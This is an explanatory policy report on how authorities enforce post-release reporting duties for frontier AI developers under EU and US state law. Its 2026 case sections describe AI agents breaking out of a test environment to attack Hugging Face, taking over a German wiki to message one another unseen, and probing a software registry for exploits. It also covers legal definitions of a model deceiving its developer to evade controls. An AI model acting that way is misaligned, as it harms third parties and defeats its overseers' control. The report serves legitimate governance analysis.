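# Enforcing reporting conditions on released AI systems when developers stop reporting

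## What is a reporting condition, and what does it mean to stop reporting?

A reporting condition requires the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to keep sending information to a public authority, or to keep publishing it, after the system's release. It is one kind of release condition, which is anything a developer must continue to do after release to keep its permission or avoid a penalty. Other release conditions concern conduct, such as protecting the model against theft. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have put reporting conditions into law for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and software agents.

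These reports are meant to reveal problems that testing before release misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point to unforeseen uses, deliberate attacks and behaviour that emerges only in deployment. The developer is usually best placed to notice such failures, and Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, start their case for reporting from that access to information. Authorities have few resources to gather the information themselves. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, note that the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal government's technical body for AI oversight, had $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in the developer Anthropic. Such an authority depends heavily on what developers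 choose to report, and loses much of its information about a system when they stop.

### The parts of a reporting condition

A complete reporting condition specifies who must report, what triggers the report, what it contains, when it is due, who receives it and what happens if it is not made. Gailmard and colleagues use much the same list for the systems that collect reports of harm from medicines, aircraft and computer networks. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use a shorter list of recipient, trigger, deadline and consequence, and argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any of these is missing. Their search, which left out the United States and China, found 27 provisions that impose or recommend reports of serious incidents. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence, so most lack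 at least one of the four elements.

The party with the duty to report is normally a business. Users and members of the public may report in many fields but seldom have to, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). For AI, the business may be the developer, which makes the model (EU law calls it the "provider"), or a deployer, which uses an AI system in its own work or service (some laws call it the "operator"). A bank that runs its customer chat on another company's model is a deployer. Each reports only on what it controls. Schwab and colleagues found no duty in their sample to combine reports across developers, so a failure that occurs only a few times in each of several models may never reach any one company's reporting threshold.

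A trigger can be a date or an event. A periodic report is due on a known date whether or not anything has happened. An incident report is due only after a defined event occurs or someone discovers it. The EU AI Act calls these events serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 calls them critical safety incidents, which also include some events that happen before any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

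The drafting of the definition matters a great deal because the developer usually applies it to its own case. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary rulebook that spells out duties under the Act, mentions near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. But a near miss reaches the authority only if the developer judges that it has materially undermined the model's safety case. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, call this "detection asymmetry" because the company that sees the problem also decides whether to escalate it.

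An incident report under the Code gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause and the developer's response, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Much of this is impossible to reconstruct later without records. For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used.

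Only six of the 27 provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction sample set a deadline in hours or days. Most others use words such as "promptly" or "without undue delay", or leave the deadline to rules that do not yet exist. Without a fixed period, the authority would have to argue that a delay was undue, rather than simply count the days. Schwab and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a duty without a stated period has no point at which anyone can breach it, since a court could surely find that a year's silence was undue delay.

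The recipient is usually a regulator, and outsiders may never learn what it has received. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore scores governments separately on whether a reporting channel exists, whether the law requires its use, and whether records of specific incidents are published. A country can pass the first two tests and still give the public no way to notice that reports have stopped.

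### Strong and weak forms

Reporting conditions take two forms, which differ in what happens when a report is missing. In the weak form, the only consequence is a penalty. The developer may keep offering the model while the authority notices the breach, proves it, sets a fine and defends the fine on appeal. In the strong form, permission to operate depends on the report, so the authority can suspend or withdraw permission if the report is missing. The strictest version is automatic expiry, a rule or mechanism that ends permission on a set date unless someone renews it. The authority then does not need to act, and any delay hurts the developer. But a clerical error could cut off a service that hospitals or banks rely on.

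Existing AI rules mostly take the weak form or none at all. Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence, three carry administrative fines, all under EU law, and two Brazilian ones carry corrective orders. The closest to the strong form is an Indian rule under which an online intermediary (a service that carries other people's content) can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for that content, if it fails to act. The intermediary may stay in business, but with much greater exposure to liability. Even this rule sets no deadline for reporting.

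Some reporting systems deliberately omit penalties. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database in which reports carry no threat of penalty, on the view that fear of punishment discourages reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) finds the same tension in other industries. Systems meant for learning from accidents tend to be voluntary and free of punishment, while those meant for accountability tend to be mandatory, and few achieve both aims. A penalty-free system may well collect more information from willing reporters, but it gives an authority no leverage over a developer that decides not to report.

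### Why a missing periodic report and a missing incident report differ

The authority knows a quarterly report is missing the day after it was due. Incident reports have no such schedule, so the authority can't tell whether a developer failed to report an incident or had none to report, unless someone else learns of the incident and tells the authority.

Economists have studied this difference in the theory of disclosure. Suppose buyers know that a seller has a quality score for its product, and the seller can prove the score at no cost. A seller with the best score will show it. Buyers then assume that silent sellers have lower scores, so the seller with the next-best score gains by showing its own, and the process continues until only the worst seller stays silent. Grossman and Milgrom worked out this "unravelling" separately in 1981. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019),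 reviewing later work, explains that unravelling fails when the receiver (here, the buyer) does not know how much evidence the sender (the seller) has, and the sender cannot prove that it has none. Dye (1985) analysed the simplest case, in which a sender with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes silence in that case as "indistinguishable from ignorance".

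These models concern voluntary disclosure, but the reasoning carries over to a legal duty. Let *p* be the probability that a report fell due in a given period, and *c* the probability that the developer withholds a report that is due. If nothing arrives, the probability that the developer is withholding something is

*pc* / (1 − *p* + *pc*).

For a periodic report, *p* is 1 once the date has passed, so the expression equals 1 for any *c* above zero and the authority can be certain. For an incident report, suppose that a reportable incident happens in one month out of ten and that the developer conceals half of such incidents. After a month with no report, the probability of a concealed incident is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. If the developer conceals every incident, the figure is 10%, the same rate of incidents that the authority assumed at the start, so it has learned nothing from the silence.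 Its view can change if it hears of an unreported event by some other route, and the chance of this is called the detection probability.

The number of reports is a poor guide for the same reason. A developer that files none may have a safe model, monitor it poorly, or habitually conceal what it should report.

Gailmard and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in reports that follow an event. A periodic report typically contains the developer's own assessment of its risks, whereas an incident report describes something that has happened, which leaves the developer less discretion and gives the authority facts to analyse. They are right about reports that are filed, but the developer can still choose not to file one. A partial remedy is to require each periodic report to state that no reportable incident occurred. The developer could still conceal an incident, but it would have to either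 sign a false statement or miss a deadline that the authority is monitoring.

### The ways reporting stops

For periodic reports, an outright refusal is the easiest failure to detect, because the due date passes and the developer sends nothing or says it will not report. For incident reports, an authority can identify a refusal only after it has heard of the incident and asked about it. The European Commission can ask through a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. The request has its own deadline, so a failure to answer is as visible as a missing quarterly report.

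A late periodic report is easy to spot, but a late incident report may not be. If an incident report arrives 15 days after the developer says it discovered the event, the authority cannot tell from the report alone whether the developer discovered it a month earlier. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's reporting template asks for separate start, end and detection dates but does not formally define them.

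An authority can see blank fields in a report, but a blank is not always a breach. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim favour early reports that the developer completes later, because finding the cause of a failure may take weeks. Under such a rule, an incomplete first report is lawful until the follow-up is due. A false report can look complete. In investigations by the US road-safety regulator, carmakers denied that defects existed and answered its requests in misleading language; one of them later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. A company can also stay silent by narrowly interpreting which events it must report, and this may break no rule. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that companies did not report such thefts even when the thieves had also taken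 the decryption key. States that closed the gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Sometimes the developer does not know what its own system did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the downstream effects of agents could be invisible to the companies that monitor them. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, studied incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. These were production incidents, a broader class than the harms in the statutes, so the figure is evidence of gaps in monitoring but does not measure how often developers miss those harms. People who suffer harm may not tell the developer either. In a European Commission poll on consumer products that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a problem had gone to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to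 the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. For AI, this leaves much of the knowledge about incidents with deployers. The authority cannot tell without help that a developer is unaware of an incident, and where the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that never discovers the incident may never be in breach.

Finally, there may be nobody able to report. The developer may have gone bankrupt, or it may have published open weights (model parameters that anyone can download and run), so that others now operate copies it cannot monitor. The authority will notice when a defunct company's periodic reports end, but it will not hear from that company about incidents, and a fine has little force against a firm with no assets.

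### An invented example

Suppose a developer releases a model on 4 January under two rules. It must file a risk summary within 15 days of the end of each quarter, listing any reportable incidents from that quarter, and report any serious incident within 15 days of discovering the model's part in it. The developer conceals one incident and skips one summary.

| Date | What happens | What the authority knows |
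|---|---|---|
| 15 April | The first summary arrives and lists no incidents. | The developer has met its deadline. The authority has only the developer's word for the content. |
| 20 May | An agent running on the model opens the wrong valve at a customer's plant, and two workers suffer serious burns. The customer blames a faulty sensor. | Nothing about the model's part. |
| 3 June | The developer's engineers trace the error to the model. The 15 days begin. | Nothing. |
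| 18 June | The incident deadline passes. | Nothing. The day looks like any other. |
| 15 July | The second summary is due and does not arrive. | By the next morning, that a summary is missing, but not why. |
| 15 October | The third summary arrives. It truthfully lists no incidents from July to September. | Reporting has resumed, with one gap. |
| 9 November | A contractor at the plant sends the authority the engineers' findings. | An incident took place in May, and the developer may have concealed it. |

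The authority learns of the missing summary within a day, but learns of the missing incident report only after 144 days. In July it could impose a fine under the weak form of the law or suspend permission under the strong form. On 19 June it could do neither under either form, because it did not know that anything was due. The missing summary also covers the quarter of the accident. If the developer had filed it in July, it would have had to disclose the burns or sign a false list. By skipping the summary, it avoided that choice and committed a breach that looks like an oversight.

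Even the contractor's message does not prove that the report is late. The 15 days run from discovery, so the authority must show that the developer knew of the model's part in June, and the best evidence is in the developer's logs and internal messages. If those are gone, the developer can say that it first learned of the problem from the authority's letter in November and that its report is not yet late.

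## What must developers report after release today, and what follows if they do not?

An authority's options when a report is missing depend first on which law the developer has broken. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn from the European market. California's SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, which the state's attorney general must win in court. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, so there is no permission that ends automatically when reports stop. The table shows the main duties to report incidents as they stood in early December 2026.

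| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
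| EU AI Act: high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for many systems built on the provider's own model | National law; up to 3% or €15 million where the AI Office supervises | The supervising authority can order withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | None in the act |
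| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities | Not in force until January 2027 | Not in force until January 2027 |

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Under the reporting clause, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces, the developer must track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. National Law Review points out that amendments to the Act in July 2026 delayed other duties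 but did not change this one.

Article 55 does not say how many days developers have to report. The voluntary safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for developers that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a violation of fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Each period starts on the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

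According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a developer that has reported an incident must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office can therefore tell if a developer that has reported an incident stops sending updates.

Signatories must also look for incidents by monitoring news reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and the companies that build on their models a way to report problems. A signatory that never looks breaks its commitment even if it never discovers an incident, although the AI Office would have to examine its monitoring to detect the breach.

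According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta is the most prominent developer that did not. Meta must still report "without undue delay", like other developers, but it has no fixed deadline in days. It can expect more requests for information, because the Commission has announced that it will trust signatories more. A signatory that misses the Code's deadline does not automatically breach the Act. The Commission would still have to show undue delay, though it could point out that the developer had agreed to a shorter period.

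The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, compares this with the EU's data-breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a sanction, and questions whether the principle will hold in practice. That doubt is fair, since a candid report could still reveal a different violation to the AI Office.

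### High-risk systems in the EU

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for sensitive tasks, such as ranking job applicants, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale under a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices unsafe products.

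*Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)* lists reporting deadlines of two days for a widespread infringement of fundamental rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for any other serious incident. The provider may send an incomplete first report. Each deadline runs from when the provider knows of the incident and has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm. That knowledge builds up gradually as a customer complains, engineers investigate and lawyers review the findings, so a provider can argue for a late starting date.

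It is doubtful whether anyone owes these reports yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duty took effect. In July 2026, however, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter and were not postponed, but the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A provider can therefore argue that no system is high-risk until December 2027 and that it has nothing to report before then. The Commission seems to be planning on the same basis, since its guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027.

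Many systems will be exempt even after that. Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the provider later makes significant changes to its design. New units of the same model share the exemption. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged may never have to report an incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

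### American states and the federal government

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
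- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception of the developer by its own model, under the conditions described earlier

Under the reporting section, as published at Counsel Stack, the developer has 15 days from discovering such an event to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The report could be one paragraph, since it needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and a note of whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report but does not have to, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would owe an update four weeks after its first report.

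Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also periodically send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public cannot check whether developers submit these summaries or the incident reports, because both are exempt from California's public records law. Each year from 2027, the Office must publish anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, so outsiders will see totals at most.

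New York and Illinois will also require reports from the beginning of 2027, under the RAISE Act and SB 315. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that both acts use essentially California's definition of a reportable event but shorten the deadline to 72 hours. New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the definition, and Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described California's definition as narrow and gave the original deadlines.

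They also found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Because Congress had not passed the reporting duty as a statute, the revocation ended it, and developers could then stop reporting without breaking any federal rule.

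Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to four layers of internal controls and audits when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The accord has never had legal force, so the government cannot fine a signatory for abandoning it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, but a case about misleading consumers would not oblige the company to resume reporting.

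Under SB 53, a federal standard could become enforceable in California, even if it is guidance that is not binding under federal law. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to do so.

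### Does an escape during testing count?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office, and commentators disagree about whether the AI Act required it to.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the serious harms described earlier (to people, property, the environment or critical infrastructure) or to an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

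On the narrow reading, which Fischer and Presta consider arguable, the Hugging Face intrusion produced none of these. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. A developer could also argue that an internal evaluation of an unreleased model is exempt, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release.

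Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take the wider view that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, though they warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the article for the narrow reading, but only that warning fits it. The definition offers some support for the wider view. It includes indirect results, so an intrusion that exposes personal data could infringe the fundamental right that data-protection law protects. Serious damage to a company's computer systems could also be harm to property. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and a break-in at another company is hard to describe as laboratory work. A signatory to the Code would also find it awkward to claim that cybersecurity breaches were never reportable, because the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

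The narrow reading still seems strong for an intrusion that exposes no personal data and damages nothing, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data. That reading makes the duty to report depend partly on luck. If an agent breaks into a server and finds customer records, the developer probably has to report it, but if the server is empty, the developer can argue that nothing serious happened, even though its controls failed in the same way.

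California officials decided that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. Three of the state's four categories of reportable incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The fourth, deception of the developer, excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI's proposal also covers models in training and evaluation but is narrower, applying only to behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

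Once the AI Office knows about an escape, the definition of a serious incident matters less, because the Office can demand information about how the developer manages risk whether or not the incident was serious. The definition matters most for escapes that nobody outside the company knows about, because a developer that relies on the narrow reading can leave them unreported. If the incident comes out later, the developer can produce a lawyer's opinion to show that it acted neither intentionally nor negligently. The Commission must establish intent or negligence before it can impose a fine.

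### Who sets the content

Legislatures have set the duty to report incidents, but they let developers write many of their other obligations. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The developer chooses its own commitments on the topics the state lists. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report an incident.

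Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model before release. If the developer releases a model without such a test, the attorney general can sue. But the developer can first change the promise to outside testing "where practicable" without anyone's approval. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days of a material change, and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. After the change, releasing a model without outside testing probably isn't a violation. A cautious developer with detailed commitments therefore runs a greater legal risk than one whose framework promises little, which discourages detailed commitments.

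The developer can also change when its periodic reports are due. Its summaries of risk from internal use are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies to the Office in writing. A developer could propose annual summaries, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a year was unreasonable. The statute sets the definition of a critical safety incident and the 15-day deadline, so the developer cannot change either.

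Developers that sign the EU Code write their own safety frameworks too, but the Code prescribes more of the contents. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate such risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer that deletes a commitment from its framework still has those duties.

Providers of high-risk systems will have more freedom over monitoring than under the original Act. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan and instead provides for guidance with a voluntary template. Providers will largely decide what to look for, and that choice affects which incidents they discover and have to report.

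### From a missing report to a recall in the EU

Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can alert the AI Office to a missing report, since Article 89 gives them a right to complain about the model's developer, as Mondaq explains.

The Commission can then send a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August 2026. The Commission can easily prove that a developer missed the deadline, but it depends on the developer for the answer. A developer that has concealed an incident from the AI Office may conceal it again.

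If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists issues an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. According to CMS, the draft rules for these evaluations let the Commission demand access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final rules, which are in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, entered into force on 10 August 2026. The developer must grant this access. Officials could test a model on sale by using it as ordinary customers do, but that would not show them its weights or the company's logs. Officials would also learn more from an evaluation about what a model can do than about what it did at a particular customer's plant in May. Christoph adds that the responsible unit is small and that few independent evaluators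 are qualified for the work.

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measures from a developer. The first, in the official text at the European Commission's *Article 93*, is compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. They do not include the duty to report incidents, which is in Article 55. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* lists the other two: mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

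This wording makes it hard for the Commission to order a recall simply because a report is missing. The Commission cannot use the first ground to order the developer to obey Article 55. It cannot use the second without an evaluation, which a developer can obstruct by refusing access. The third requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", but a developer would surely argue in court that withdrawing a widely used model over one missing document was neither. The Commission would have a much better case if it could show a continuing, unreported danger, but for that it needs the information the developer is withholding.

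The Commission can impose fines under Article 101 for a breach of the Act, including Article 55, and for refusing to provide information, give access or take a requested measure. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply, and the developer can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice. A fine is the only one of the four steps that can go ahead if the developer refuses to cooperate at all, provided that the Commission has evidence from elsewhere or relies on the refusal itself. A withdrawal still requires the developer to stop offering the model, and if it does not, the Act provides for another fine.

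The AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems than over models. The Omnibus gave it supervision of most systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data, with police help if the company obstructs an inspection. It can also impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until the company complies. These powers enforce only the rules for systems, so if a company fails to report a serious incident as Article 55 requires, the AI Office has to rely on its weaker powers over models.

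### From a missing report to a judgment in California

In California, only the attorney general can sue. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. It may, but need not, review reports from the public, which are one of the few ways it could learn of an incident that a developer has concealed. The reporting section gives the Office no power to demand a missing report or to inspect a developer. Employees can report dangers under a separate part of the law.

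Once the attorney general has a lead, they can use the state's general investigative powers to subpoena documents and witnesses, and can ask a court to enforce the subpoena if the developer resists. The attorney general can then file a civil complaint. To win, they must show that the event met the definition of a critical safety incident, and that the developer discovered it and did not report it within 15 days. The court then sets a penalty based on the severity of the violation, and the developer can appeal.

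The case never requires the developer's consent, and a company that ignores the lawsuit can lose by default. But its cooperation matters for proving the date of discovery, because a court order cannot recover records the developer no longer has.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. A company with a powerful model and $100 million in revenue must report, but it faces no penalty under this section if it does not.

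SB 53 does not authorize the court to suspend the model, however long the developer fails to report. The attorney general might ask for an injunction under California's general law against unlawful business practices. A judge would hold a hearing before ordering that particular company to do or stop something, and the developer could keep offering the model until the judge issued the order.

### The penalties in numbers

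For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of turnover, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU maximum of 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. To reach that amount, California would need to prove 600 violations and obtain the maximum penalty for each. The penalty section does not specify whether a month without reporting counts as one violation or 30.

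The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €50 million in turnover could be fined up to 30% of its turnover.

Under Article 101, a developer of a general-purpose model that refuses a request for information can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same cap as for a breach of the underlying duty. Mondaq gives these figures, but Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, which comes from Article 99 and applies to misleading information about AI systems. For the $20 billion developer, the cap is $600 million under Article 101 and would be $200 million under Christoph's figure. Under the lower cap, that developer could reduce its maximum fine for a serious breach by $400 million by refusing to answer, as long as the Commission could not prove the breach without its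 help.

The periodic penalty payments for AI systems can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. For the same developer, that is up to about $2.7 million a day, which is more than California's maximum for a whole violation, and about $1 billion for a year of refusal. Article 101 contains no daily payment for models, so a developer that was fined for failing to report an incident with its model and still remained silent would owe nothing more until the Commission completed another case against it.

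## What happened in 2026 when AI developers reported late, partly or not at all?

By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor any California court had found an AI developer in breach of a duty to report an incident. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a series of breakouts by AI agents that companies often disclosed to the public weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. But late public disclosure breaches a reporting duty only if the law required the developer to report that event to an authority and the developer missed the deadline. Outsiders could rarely establish either point. The authorities have mostly demanded information about how developers test and secure their models, and California has sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

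### The attack on Hugging Face

According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office, which Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms without giving a date. If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, and OpenAI first knew of its models' involvement on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July.

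In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened California's lawsuit in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. A deadline for reporting those earlier escapes may have started to run if staff saw the signs and ignored them. If staff missed the signs, no deadline had started, and poor monitoring would have protected the company from a charge of late reporting.

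Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but this overstates the exclusion, which covers only a model's deception of its developer. If the agents had escaped OpenAI's control and killed someone, OpenAI would have had to report it even though the escape began in a test.

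Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener now considers the veto a mistake. A spokesperson for Newsom told the news site Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, though according to Constantin it had previously opposed the act.

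### The German wiki

The next case to become public had begun earlier, in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity. Reuters linked it to OpenAI in early September, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

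Reuters also established that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly. If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, waiting weeks to report it would have missed the five-day deadline. But OpenAI may have told the AI Office privately during those weeks. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the Commission, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki but refused to say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was late in reporting to the AI Office or only in telling the public.

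OpenAI may have had no duty to report the wiki at all. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. As The Next Web observes, the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete damage.

### RubyGems and what OpenAI told Brussels

On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of a third case. They said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software, and had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws.

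A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv acknowledged in its article that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, although its headline presented the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules. The missing report would be a breach only if the incident was serious within the meaning of the Act, and OpenAI's account, if accurate, describes no such incident.

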